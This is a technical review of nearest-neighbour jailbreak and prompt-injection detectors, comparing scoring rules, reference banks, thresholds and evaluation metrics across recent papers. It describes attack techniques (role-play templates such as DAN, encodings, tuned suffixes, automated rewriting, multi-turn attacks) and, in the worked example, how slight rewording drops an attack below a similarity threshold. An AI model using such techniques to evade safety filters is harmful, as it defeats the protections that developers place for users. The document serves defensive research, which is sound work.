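# Nearest-neighbour jailbreak detectors: comparing prompts with a bank of known attacks

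## How a nearest-neighbour jailbreak detector scores a prompt

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model answer anyway. One common kind tells the model to play a character who has no rules. Others hide the request in an encoding such as base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, or add a string of odd characters that a search program has tuned until the model complies. People post jailbreaks on forums and researchers gather them into datasets (Chang, Chu and colleagues, *GuardrailAgent*, 2026), so a defender can collect many of them before anyone tries them on the defender's own model.

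A nearest-neighbour jailbreak detector turns each incoming prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and compares it with the stored vectors of known attacks, known ordinary prompts, or both. It flags the prompt if its vector is too close to the stored attacks or too far from the stored ordinary prompts. The application can then refuse flagged prompts and send the rest to the model.

Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking, but it targets an application rather than the model's safety training. The injected text tries to override the instructions the application has given its model, for instance with a command hidden in a web page that the model is summarising. Many studies don't separate the two in their counts. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) pools them into a single malicious class, and *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues,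 2026) takes its 13,811 stored "jailbreak prompts" from a dataset of prompt injections.

### From text to vector

The vector can come from a separate embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, called a sentence embedding, and is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Alanova and colleagues use BGE-M3, which produces 1,024 numbers per prompt. Because BGE-M3 is multilingual, a request in Russian should land near the same request in English. This kind of detector needs no access to the model it protects, so it works just as well with a commercial model that the defender can reach only over the internet.

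The vector can also come from inside a language model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, called an activation or hidden state. The detector takes these activations from a model called the backbone, which can be the protected model itself.

A 500-token prompt on a 32-layer backbone produces 16,000 activation vectors, so a detector has to pick some, usually those at the prompt's final token. In these models each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the final token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. Azov and colleagues also tried averaging over all positions, but the last-token activation did better in three of their four combinations of backbone and input type. On text, averaging over positions made the detector wrongly flag more than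 80% of ordinary prompts on both backbones. They also score the prompt separately at each layer in a range and average those scores. A few systems, including the guardrail kNNGuard, combine activations with sentence embeddings.

### The reference bank, and what "training-free" means

The stored vectors make up the reference bank, which papers also call a codebook, vector database or knowledge base. An attack-only bank holds known attacks, a benign-only bank holds ordinary prompts, and a labelled bank holds both, with a label on each. The bank in kNNGuard has 100 prompts, the codebook of Alanova and colleagues has 13,811, and the pooled set that Azov and colleagues use has roughly 65,000.

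To build a bank, the defender runs each prompt once through the embedding model or the backbone and saves the result. When a new type of attack appears, the defender adds a row to the bank, whereas a trained classifier has to be retrained on new labelled examples. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026) report in *kNNGuard* that moving their detector to a new subject requires only a new labelled bank, which takes under ten seconds to build.

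Alanova and colleagues, among others, call these detectors "training-free", which is a slight overstatement. The detectors don't require fitting weights to attacks, but they rely on an embedding model or backbone that was trained for another purpose and on a bank of prompts that somebody labelled. The defender must also choose a few settings, such as the number of neighbours and the score at which to flag a prompt, and normally does so using labelled validation data. Azov and colleagues used more than 20,000 validation examples for this.

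### Three scoring rules

All the rules start from a measure of closeness. The most common is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors, $\cos(u,v)$, equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is $d = 1 - \cos(u,v)$. Some detectors use straight-line distance instead, but the two measures always put the neighbours in the same order if the vectors are scaled to length 1. This follows from the identity $\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2(1-\cos(u,v))$, which *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses for vectors scaled this way.

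The simplest rule needs only an attack-only bank $A$. The score of a prompt $x$, with vector $v(x)$, is its highest similarity to any stored attack:

$$s_{\max}(x) = \max_{a \in A} \cos(v(x), a)$$

The detector flags the prompt if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Alanova and colleagues use this rule. A single stored attack is enough to trigger it, so the defender can easily explain a flag by looking up the attack that matched, but one mislabelled entry in the bank can cause false alarms. Chang and colleagues reduce this dependence on a single entry by basing the score on the three most similar stored jailbreaks.

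A labelled bank allows a vote. The detector finds the $k$ stored vectors closest to the new one, known as its $k$ nearest neighbours, and computes the share of them that are attacks. Write $N_k(x)$ for those neighbours and let $y_i$ be 1 if neighbour $i$ is an attack and 0 if it is an ordinary prompt. Azov and colleagues apply the plain vote at each layer:

$$s_{\text{vote}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} y_i$$

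kNNGuard gives closer neighbours more say. According to Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, its score weights each vote by one over the neighbour's cosine distance $d_i$:

$$s_{\text{weighted}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} y_i / d_i}{\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} 1/d_i}$$

Weighting also gives a wider choice of thresholds. With $k=3$, the plain vote can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, while the weighted vote can take any value between 0 and 1.

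With a benign-only bank there are no attacks to resemble, so the score measures strangeness instead. If $d_{(k)}(x)$ is the distance from the prompt to its $k$-th nearest ordinary prompt, then

$$s_{\text{far}}(x) = d_{(k)}(x)$$

and the detector flags the prompt when this distance exceeds the threshold. With $k=1$ it is simply the distance to the closest ordinary prompt.

This last rule is the oldest of them in its modern form, and it comes from image recognition. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image to detect pictures unlike anything in a classifier's training data, and they set the threshold using only familiar images. Ganguly and colleagues later applied the idea to prompts, using a more elaborate set of neighbour statistics instead of a single distance.

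### A worked example

Suppose a bank holds three attacks and three ordinary prompts, and a new prompt arrives that is a jailbreak. Its cosine similarities are 0.82, 0.74 and 0.51 to the attacks, and 0.79, 0.66 and 0.40 to the ordinary prompts. It is very similar to one known attack and nearly as similar to one harmless request, as one would expect of a jailbreak disguised as, say, a request for a short story.

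The highest-similarity rule gives the prompt a score of 0.82, so it flags the prompt at a threshold of 0.80. That threshold is plausible, since Alanova and colleagues arrived at 0.79 for English prompts on two of their four test sets.

With $k=3$, the nearest neighbours are the attack at 0.82, the ordinary prompt at 0.79 and the attack at 0.74. Two of the three are attacks, so the plain vote is 2/3. In the weighted vote, each neighbour's weight is one over its distance, so distances of 0.18, 0.21 and 0.26 give weights of 5.56, 4.76 and 3.85. The attacks account for 9.40 of the total 14.16, or about 0.66. Both scores are above a threshold of 0.5, so the detector flags the prompt.

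Under the benign-only rule with $k=1$, the nearest ordinary prompt is at distance 0.21. This is below the cut-off of 0.30, so the detector classifies the incoming prompt as ordinary and lets it through.

Now suppose the attacker changes the prompt a little, and each of the three attack similarities drops by 0.06, to 0.76, 0.68 and 0.45, while the similarities to ordinary prompts stay put. (Real rewording is messier, since it moves all six numbers by different amounts.)

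| Rule | Flags when | Original prompt | After the drop of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity to an attack | score is at least 0.80 | 0.82, flagged | 0.76, missed |
| Plain vote, k = 3 | score is at least 0.5 | 0.67, flagged | 0.67, flagged |
| Weighted vote, k = 3 | score is at least 0.5 | 0.66, flagged | 0.60, flagged |
| Distance to nearest ordinary prompt | distance is above 0.30 | 0.21, missed | 0.21, missed |

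The highest-similarity rule fails because it depends on an absolute similarity value, which has fallen below the threshold. The vote depends on how the stored prompts rank by similarity, and the same three are still the closest, although the ordinary one now comes first. The benign-only score does not change because nothing about the ordinary prompts changed.

Voting can still miss an altered attack. If the attack similarities fall by 0.09 instead of 0.06, the second attack drops to 0.65, just behind the ordinary prompt at 0.66. Two of the three neighbours are then ordinary, so the plain vote falls to 1/3 and the prompt gets through. The threshold of 0.5 is also low. When Azov and colleagues tuned their detector to raise almost no false alarms, its thresholds for text ranged from 0.61 to 0.85 depending on the backbone. At a threshold of 0.65, the weighted vote would flag the original prompt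 and miss the altered one.

The benign-only miss is just as easy to reverse. The second-nearest ordinary prompt is at distance 0.34, so with $k=2$ and the same cut-off, the detector would have flagged the prompt both times.

### Thresholds, error rates and the trouble with AUROC

Since so much hangs on the threshold, how does a defender set it? The usual method starts from the false positive rate, the share of ordinary prompts that the detector wrongly flags. The defender picks a budget $\alpha$, say 1%, scores a set $C$ of ordinary prompts, and puts the threshold where only that share of them scores higher. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write this as

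$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the quantile: the value that a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the scores do not exceed. With 1,000 ordinary prompts and a 1% budget, about ten of them score above the line. With 200 prompts only two do, so a couple of odd prompts can shift the threshold a good deal.

The target false positive rate holds only for traffic that resembles $C$. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on Dolly, a clean set of written instructions. One of their detectors then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, depending on the backbone.

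Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so neither figure means much without the other. The most useful single number for a filter in daily use is recall at 1% false positives, which is the recall when the threshold is set so that the detector flags at most 1 in 100 ordinary prompts.

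The false positive rate is held to 1% because ordinary prompts can far outnumber attacks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks and a detector has 80% recall. At a 1% false positive rate, it catches 80 attacks and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 ordinary prompts. At 5%, it wrongly flags 495. Attacks may well be rarer in real traffic, which would raise the ratio of false alarms to caught attacks.

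Many papers report F1 instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks. With TP for attacks caught, FP for ordinary prompts wrongly flagged and FN for attacks missed, it comes to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

F1 depends on the mix of attacks and ordinary prompts in the test set, so F1 scores from test sets with different mixes are not comparable. The detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.57 on the 10,000 prompts above, but 0.88 on a test set of 100 attacks and 100 ordinary prompts.

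AUROC avoids that problem and needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, with ties counting as half, and *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) computes it this way. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

AUROC gives equal weight to every ordinary prompt, while a strict threshold depends only on the 1% that score highest. A detector that scores every attack above 92% of ordinary prompts and below the other 8% has an AUROC of 0.92. But its recall at 1% false positives is zero, because any threshold that lets 99% of ordinary prompts through is higher than every attack's score.

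Tehabsim and colleagues tested Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), a detector that ranks a bank of 800 harmful and 800 ordinary prompts by distance from the new prompt at each layer, and flags prompts whose pattern of ranks looks abnormal. With the Llama-3 backbone, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 against a family of attacks that pair a template with a tuned suffix, but at a 5% false positive rate it caught only one attack in 500. With Llama-2, recall on the same family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The attack scores were bunched just below the threshold.

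The gap between AUROC and recall persists when averaged over all twelve attack families in that study. On Llama-3, MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.962, but its mean recall was 74.2% at a 5% false-positive rate and 17.4% at a 1% rate. The highest-similarity rule also misses most attacks at a low false-positive rate. Alanova and colleagues tested it on English prompts from the dataset that supplied their bank, and measured an AUROC of 0.83 and a recall of 25.6% at a 1% false-positive rate.

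When attacks are rare, a detector can raise many more false alerts than true ones. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studies a related problem, detecting when malicious text has taken over an AI agent. One detector in the paper had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of cases were attacks, a threshold aimed at 80% recall gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

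Abdelfattah and colleagues lead with F1 and Ronchetti reports AUROC, so neither headline figure gives the recall a user would get at a strict threshold. Another common measure, FPR95, changed meaning when it was carried over from images to prompts. Ganguly and colleagues use it for the share of ordinary prompts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. Sun and colleagues use it for the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones, which is the opposite kind of error.

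## The case for a bank of known attacks, and for a classifier trained on it

The simplest reference bank holds only attacks. The argument for it is that many people who jailbreak a model copy somebody else's prompt. A typical forum jailbreak is a template with several paragraphs that cast the model as a character without rules, followed by a gap for the request. Two people can use the same template for different requests and send mostly the same text. Their prompts should have nearly the same embedding, so one stored copy should be enough to catch the next.

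Chang and colleagues, who built GuardrailAgent, tested this fairly directly. They started with an empty bank and sent the system one family of attacks at a time. Whenever a jailbreak passed the prompt check but a second check caught it in the model's answer, the system added the prompt to the bank. On four families (AIM, Devmode, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz), detection rose to nearly 100% after a few additions. AutoDAN varies its wording automatically, but every variant still tells the model to role-play in a "Developer Mode", so the embeddings stay close together. Detection was much weaker on PAIR and TAP, which use a second language model to keep rewriting the prompt until the target complies. The resulting prompts have less in common with each other.

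Old templates also still work on some models, so catching them is useful. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) collected jailbreaks from forums, code repositories and research papers and tested them on six open models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Prompts from the DAN family ("Do Anything Now", a role-play template that appeared on Reddit in 2022) succeeded 27% of the time, while prompts from another Reddit forum never succeeded.

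Looking up the stored attack behind a flag is useful even when the flag is wrong. Chang and colleagues print two of their false alarms. In one, a harmless request for a debugging exercise for interns matched a stored "jailbreak" that told the model to play a "Coding Mentor". In the other, a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome matched a fill-in form for planning a trip. Both entries came from a public collection of forum jailbreaks, but the printed excerpts contain nothing a model would refuse. Chang and colleagues attribute the errors to conservative matching, but it seems at least as likely that the bank contains ordinary prompts mislabelled as attacks. If so, the defender can use the false alarms to find those entries and delete them.

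### From Rebuff to GuardrailAgent

Open-source developers were already building banks like this in 2023. *Rebuff* (Pienaar and Anver, 2023) describes a prompt-injection filter with four layers: hand-written rules, a language model that inspects the prompt, a database of embeddings of past attacks, and a canary word. The canary word is a secret string that the filter adds to the application's instructions. If the string appears in the model's output, somebody has probably tricked the model into leaking those instructions. The filter then stores the embedding of the prompt responsible so that it can recognise the attack next time. The project's page warned that Rebuff was still a prototype and could not give complete protection.

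Adam Swanda's scanner Vigil followed later that year. According to Help Net Security's *Vigil*, it too combined a vector database with other scanners, and it could add a prompt to the database automatically once enough of the scanners had flagged it. Swanda did not expect anyone to use Vigil directly in production. As the installation notes in Vigil's *Security scanner for LLM prompts* point out, similarity search in any such bank works only if the model that embeds new prompts also produced the stored vectors.

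GuardrailAgent is a much more elaborate version of the same idea. Its bank holds about 2,400 jailbreaks from a forum collection, ToxicChat, and JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that includes prompts produced by several attack methods. The first check scores a prompt using the three most similar jailbreaks in the bank. If the prompt passes, a second check compares it with summaries of 30 research papers on attack methods. A summary might match an attack even if the bank holds nothing with similar wording.

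The two checks together caught 93.1% of jailbreaks before the model answered with ChatGLM3-6B as the target, 90.9% with Vicuna-7B and 92.0% with GPT-3.5-turbo. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 67.6% of the prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts and Llama Guard 4 only 0.1%, so part of the gap in recall may come from GuardrailAgent being set to flag prompts more readily.

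The 93.1% is weaker evidence for the bank than it looks. When Chang and colleagues ran the two checks separately, the paper summaries alone were enough for strong detection on most attack families. The stored prompts were more useful on PAIR and TAP, the families with the most varied wording. The bank also contains the same kinds of attack as the test set. It includes JailbreakBench prompts produced by PAIR and GCG (the best-known method for tuning a suffix of odd characters), and the test includes PAIR and GCG attacks. The AIM and Devmode templates in the test come from the same research on forum jailbreaks that supplied much of the bank. The 93.1% therefore mostly measures recall on familiar kinds of attack, though supporters of the approach can fairly answer that recognising familiar attacks is what they promise.

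GuardrailAgent is also slow for a filter. A language model drives its checks, which take 6.8 seconds and about 10,000 tokens per prompt on average. A plain similarity lookup doesn't need these checks.

Jaiswal and colleagues tested a simpler version, a similarity search against stored attacks, alongside four other defences that need no retraining. They sent 74 prompts to six small models under each defence, choosing longer and more complex prompts than in their test without defences. The similarity search beat a keyword and pattern filter, but about 25% to 30% of the attacks still succeeded on the larger models. The most effective defence had a second language model read each answer before the user saw it, which can double the running time.

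### A bank of 13,811 attacks

Alanova and colleagues give the most detailed results for an attack-only bank. They took 15,237 prompts labelled unsafe from the training portion of a public dataset, prompt-injection-safety, and removed duplicates, very short prompts and malformed ones. They then ran two guard models (classifiers that judge whether a prompt is unsafe) on the remaining prompts and kept those that at least one model judged unsafe. This left 13,811 prompts. Requiring one vote instead of two keeps attacks that one model misses, but it also lets in more mislabelled prompts, which cause more false alarms.

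The bank then stayed fixed, and the filter applied the highest-similarity rule to it. Alanova and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest recall on held-out prompts from the same dataset while keeping false positives to at most 1%.

They tested the filter on four datasets. Two of them, prompt-injection-safety itself and safe-guard-prompt-injection, consist mainly of prompt injections and jailbreaks that follow familiar patterns. The unsafe prompts in the other two, JailbreakBench and NVIDIA's content-safety dataset Aegis 2.0, are much more varied. JailbreakBench has 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts. They drew 500 unsafe and 500 safe prompts from each of the other three datasets.

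| Test set | English AUROC | English recall at 1% false positives | Reported fall in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt-injection-safety (source of the bank) | 0.829 | 25.6% | 96.2% |
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 0.993 | 91.9% | 50.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 23.0% | 43.7% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.615 | 3.3% | 18.6% |

The result on safe-guard-prompt-injection is the best evidence for the attack-only bank. None of the stored attacks came from that dataset, yet the filter caught more than 90% of the dataset's English attacks and flagged only 1% of its ordinary prompts.

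Oddly, the filter did much worse on prompt-injection-safety, the dataset that supplied the bank, probably because of its ordinary prompts. Keeping false positives near 1% took a threshold of 0.79 on that dataset but only 0.68 on safe-guard-prompt-injection, so the ordinary prompts in prompt-injection-safety must lie much closer to the stored attacks. A defender who tuned the filter on safe-guard-prompt-injection and then met traffic like prompt-injection-safety would get many false positives, since even at a threshold of 0.725 the filter flagged 28.4% of that dataset's ordinary prompts.

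The results on JailbreakBench and Aegis 2.0 are harder to interpret. The English AUROC on JailbreakBench is 0.618 in one of the paper's tables and 0.719 in two others, but neither is good. Alanova and colleagues explain the weak results by the variety of the unsafe prompts, many of which follow no jailbreak template. These datasets seem to be partly the wrong test for the bank, since a blunt harmful question in a content-safety dataset is not a jailbreak, and the model's own safety training is supposed to handle it. Still, the filter can only be one layer among several, as Alanova and colleagues also conclude.

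### Where the 96.2% comes from

Two figures in the first row of the table seem to conflict. At a strict threshold, the filter caught only a quarter of the English attacks from prompt-injection-safety, yet the number of successful attacks on that dataset fell by 96.2%.

The two figures measure different things. For the second, Alanova and colleagues sent the attacks to three models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo) and counted harmful answers with and without the filter. They did this in English and in machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using two translation systems for each language. The 96.2% is an average over models and languages.

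Most of these attacks fail even without a filter. Only 14 of the 500 English attacks worked on Qwen3-4B, 45 on Llama and 61 on GPT-3.5-turbo. With the filter, none worked on any model. A filter that blocked only a quarter of attacks would be very unlikely to catch every successful one by chance, so this filter must have blocked far more than that.

The paper's appendix makes it possible to work out how many. Alongside the number of successful attacks, it gives the success rate among the attacks that passed the filter. Dividing one by the other gives the number that passed:

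$$\text{attacks that passed} = \frac{\text{successful attacks with the filter on}}{\text{success rate among attacks that passed}}$$

For one of the Russian versions on Qwen3-4B, five attacks succeeded, which was 62.5% of those that passed the filter, so eight passed. For each of the six translated versions, between 4 and 14 of the 500 attacks passed, so the filter blocked at least 97% of them.

Neither of the thresholds that Alanova and colleagues recommend would do that. Their thresholds for 1% false positives caught 23% to 25% of the translated attacks in this dataset. They also propose a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages. For one of the Arabic versions, a threshold of 0.659 caught 71.0% of attacks, so about 145 of the 500 would have passed, whereas the attack counts imply that only 14 did.

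They do not state which threshold they used for the attack counts, but a much looser one seems the most likely explanation. The test attacks and the bank come from the same dataset, so the test attacks could already have been in the bank. But an exact copy has a similarity of 1, so the strict threshold would have caught it too.

A threshold that loose would flag too many ordinary prompts for the filter to be usable in a chatbot. At the setting where the full bank caught 98.1% of English attacks on this dataset, it also flagged 80.1% of ordinary prompts. For the Russian version from Google Translate, a setting that caught 90.8% of attacks flagged 55.5% of ordinary prompts, and loosening the threshold to catch more attacks could only raise that figure.

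The same division works on the other three datasets, and here the results do line up with settings for which the paper reports false positives:

- On safe-guard-prompt-injection, the number of translated attacks that passed is close to what a threshold of 0.70 would give, with one exception. At that threshold the filter flagged no more than 0.3% of ordinary translated prompts.
- On JailbreakBench, the numbers match a setting that flagged 32% to 46% of ordinary translated prompts.
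- On Aegis 2.0, they come close to a setting that flagged about 7% to 10%.

The modest-looking 50.0% reduction is the most impressive of the four because it is the only one with drawbacks a defender could accept. Recall can also overstate protection, as the safe-guard-prompt-injection counts show. On one Russian version, the filter blocked about 72% of the attacks on Qwen3-4B but only 53% of those that would have succeeded. The attacks that got past it worked 31% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the full set.

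Recomputing the averages from the counts in the appendix, over all 21 combinations of model and input version, gives 97.5%, 63.0%, 50.8% and 24.5%, all higher than the reported figures. On Aegis 2.0, five of the seven rows for Qwen3-4B are also identical to the rows for Llama, which is unlikely for two different models and suggests a copying error. The ranking of the four datasets stays the same despite these problems, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

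### Searching the bank, or training a classifier on it

A defender who has turned thousands of known attacks into vectors can use the vectors to train an ordinary classifier instead of comparing each new prompt with them. The classifier should do better, because an embedding reflects everything about a text, including its topic, and cosine similarity can't separate the parts that matter for security from the rest. A prompt about mentoring interns is close to one about mentoring students whether or not either is an attack. A classifier can learn from labelled examples which directions in the vector space distinguish attacks from ordinary prompts, and give little weight to the others.

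Galinkin and Sablotny made this argument early, in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2025), which first appeared in December 2024. They were responding to filters such as Vigil, and asked whether the vector database was a good use of the embeddings.

They pooled three sources. By far the largest was a collection of 16,545 prompts, 1,405 of them jailbreaks, from the research on forum jailbreaks that also supplied prompts for GuardrailAgent's bank. They added 126 jailbreaks that they generated with AutoDAN and TAP, and a public set of 1,306 prompts split about evenly between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. After removing duplicates, they had 1,580 jailbreaks and 15,505 ordinary prompts, and they kept a fifth for testing.

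Four embedding models turned the prompts into vectors of 768 to 4,096 numbers. The classifiers trained on these vectors were neural networks, random forests (many decision trees that vote) and XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees. The distance search averaged the scores of the 1, 3, 5 or 10 closest stored prompts, counting jailbreaks as positive and ordinary prompts as negative. Storing both kinds of prompt gives the search more information than a bank of attacks alone would. The search worked best with NV-Embed, the model with the longest vectors.

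| Detector | Vectors | F1 | False positive rate | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Snowflake | 0.833 | 0.9% | 21.9% |
| Random forest | Meta DPR | 0.829 | 0.9% | 23.1% |
| Random forest | NV-EmbedQA-E5 | 0.824 | 0.9% | 23.8% |
| Neural network | NV-Embed | 0.824 | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| Search, closest prompt | NV-Embed | 0.793 | 3.1% | 12.0% |
| Search, 10 closest prompts | NV-Embed | 0.754 | 4.1% | 12.6% |

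All the classifiers beat the search on F1, and Galinkin and Sablotny concluded that a classifier on top of embeddings was the better design. But only the neural network used the same vectors as the search, and its F1 was just 0.03 higher. On a test set of roughly 3,100 ordinary prompts and 320 jailbreaks, the neural network would raise about 73 false alarms and miss 42 jailbreaks, while the single-neighbour search would raise 97 and miss 38.

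The random forests have a clearer advantage, but only in false alarms. They flag about a third as many ordinary prompts as the search but miss nearly twice as many jailbreaks. That is worthwhile if attacks are rare, as they probably are in most real traffic. But the two methods were compared at different thresholds and on different sets of vectors. Recall at 1% false positives for every detector would show which is better, but Galinkin and Sablotny do not report it. The search and the classifiers also may not have been tested on the same prompts, because the F1 in the table for the single-neighbour search equals its average from cross-validation (repeated training and testing on different splits) to four decimal places.

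The classifiers' results on other datasets varied widely. On JailbreakHub, a set of forum jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, the random forest with Snowflake vectors had an F1 of 0.960 with 0.4% false positives, while PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, had an F1 of 0.303. But most of the training data came from the same researchers' collection as JailbreakHub. On ToxicChat, which has prompts from real users, the same random forest missed 81% of the jailbreaks and its F1 fell to 0.283, well below PromptGuard's 0.529. Like a bank of known attacks, a classifier trained on them does well mainly on attacks similar to those it has seen. Galinkin and Sablotny did not publish results for the distance search on either set, so we don't know whether the search would have done better or worse.

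Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who developed the MTK detector in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, argue that distances at any single layer fail once an attacker optimises against them. But they accept that even a detector based on embedding distance can be nearly perfect on simple hand-written jailbreaks such as DAN.

They cite Galinkin and Sablotny for this, which is not quite right. The near-perfect scores in that work, 0.960 on JailbreakHub and 0.974 in cross-validation, came from trained random forests, while the distance search averaged 0.793. Better support for the concession comes from Alanova and colleagues, who report an AUROC of 0.993 on safe-guard-prompt-injection, and from the template families that GuardrailAgent learned after a few examples. Even with that AUROC, the filter missed 8% of English attacks at a 1% false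 positive rate.

### Adding an attack without refitting

The usual argument for a bank is that new attacks can be added without retraining, which Jaiswal and colleagues count among the main advantages of the vector approach. This matters most in comparison with large guard models, which take a lot of compute to retrain, and less in comparison with the classifiers of Galinkin and Sablotny, who point out that a random forest on top of a fixed embedding model takes little compute to refit.

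There is a better version of the reply, which concerns predictability and follows from the highest-similarity rule. Suppose $A$ is the current bank and $A'$ is the same bank with one more attack. The maximum over a larger set can't be smaller, so for every prompt $x$:

$$s_{\max}^{A'}(x) \ge s_{\max}^{A}(x)$$

As long as the threshold stays the same, adding an attack to the bank cannot make the filter miss a prompt it used to catch. But retraining a classifier can change its decision on any prompt, including attacks it used to flag, so a defender who retrains has to test the whole classifier again.

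The inequality also means that adding an attack can never remove a false alarm, so the false positive rate can only stay level or rise as the bank grows. Alanova and colleagues saw both recall and false positives rise when they used more of their bank. A defender who has promised to flag no more than 1% of ordinary prompts will eventually have to raise the threshold, and the filter may then miss attacks it used to catch.

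Deleting an entry from an attack-only bank can only lower scores, so it cannot create new false alarms if the threshold stays fixed. Removing the "Coding Mentor" prompt could reduce recall if real attacks happened to match it. To make the same change in a classifier, the defender would have to correct the label, refit the model and then check what else had changed.

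## The case for a bank of both attacks and ordinary prompts, read from the model's activations

An attack-only bank gives a detector no information about what ordinary prompts look like. If GuardrailAgent's bank had also included some ordinary travel questions, several would probably have been closer to the Rome itinerary request than the stored trip-planning form was, and in a vote they would have outnumbered it.

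The other half of the case for a labelled bank concerns the source of the vectors. Three recent detectors, kNNGuard, SALLIE and K-nearest Contrastive Detection, take them from a language model's activations. Their papers argue that activations reflect what a prompt is meant to do, while sentence embeddings mostly reflect its topic.

### What storing both classes adds

In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) tested JailDAM, a detector that learns only from ordinary inputs. It learns to compress and rebuild their vectors, and flags any new input that it rebuilds badly. On a test set like the one its developers used, JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.913. Hua and colleagues then added harmless inputs of kinds that its training data lacked, such as questions about medical scans. Recall hardly changed,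 but the AUROC fell to 0.706 and precision fell from 95% to 57%, because JailDAM flagged harmless inputs that were unfamiliar.

They then trained a second copy of the same network on attacks and scored each input by the difference between the two networks' reconstruction errors. On a harder benchmark that mixes text and images, the AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915. Both versions used the same kind of vectors, so most of the improvement probably came from adding the attacks.

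Statistics gives a reason to expect this. Let $p_{\text{att}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{ord}}(x)$ be the densities of attacks and ordinary prompts around the vector of prompt $x$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate catches more attacks than one that flags $x$ when the ratio $p_{\text{att}}(x)/p_{\text{ord}}(x)$ is above a cut-off. Neighbour distances give a rough estimate of that ratio. If the $k$-th nearest of $n$ stored vectors lies at distance $r$ in $D$ dimensions, the density is roughly proportional to $k/(n r^D)$. With the same $k$ for both classes, this gives

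$$\log\frac{p_{\text{att}}(x)}{p_{\text{ord}}(x)} \approx \log\frac{n_{\text{ord}}}{n_{\text{att}}} + D\,\log\frac{r_{\text{ord}}}{r_{\text{att}}}$$

A bank of only ordinary prompts gives $r_{\text{ord}}$ and a bank of only attacks gives $r_{\text{att}}$, but the ratio needs both. A question about a medical scan may be far from every stored ordinary prompt, but the detector should not treat that distance as a sign of an attack if the question is even further from every stored attack.

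The guarantee requires future attacks to come from the same distribution as the stored ones. If a new kind of jailbreak is far from everything in the bank, its score depends on which class is slightly closer. Voting has the same weakness, because there are always $k$ nearest neighbours, however distant. Hua and colleagues saw this with multi-turn jailbreaks, which build up to a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Their detectors failed on these attacks until the training data included some examples.

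### Why activations

Abdelfattah and colleagues point out that a harmless programming question and a malicious request to run code can use much the same language. Hua and colleagues give the example of one person asking how to snipe the best deals on a shopping site and another asking how to snipe someone at the same site. An embedding model may well place these two prompts close together.

A safety-trained language model should answer the question about deals and refuse the one about shooting. It computes its first word of output from the last-token activation at the final layer, so if it treats the two prompts differently, their activations there must differ too. But the model does not refuse a successful jailbreak, so this argument does not guarantee that the jailbreak's activation will differ from an ordinary prompt's. These detectors therefore rely on a stronger assumption, which has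 to be tested by experiment, that harmful intent still leaves a trace in some layer even when the model complies.

Hua and colleagues isolated the effect of the vectors fairly well by applying the same rule, based on distance to the three nearest ordinary inputs, to two sets of vectors. The AUROC was 0.964 with activations from LLaVA, a model that handles both text and images, and 0.887 with embeddings from FLAVA, a separate embedding model. Most of the test inputs were images with text, so the result may not hold for text alone.

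They also claim to have proved that a detector needs the target model's activations, because simple classifiers on FLAVA embeddings had an AUROC of only about 0.6 on their harder benchmark. This claim is too strong, because the FLAVA classifiers were k-means clustering and logistic regression, which are much simpler than the methods they applied to activations. The two-network version of JailDAM, which reached 0.915, also used embeddings from outside the target model.

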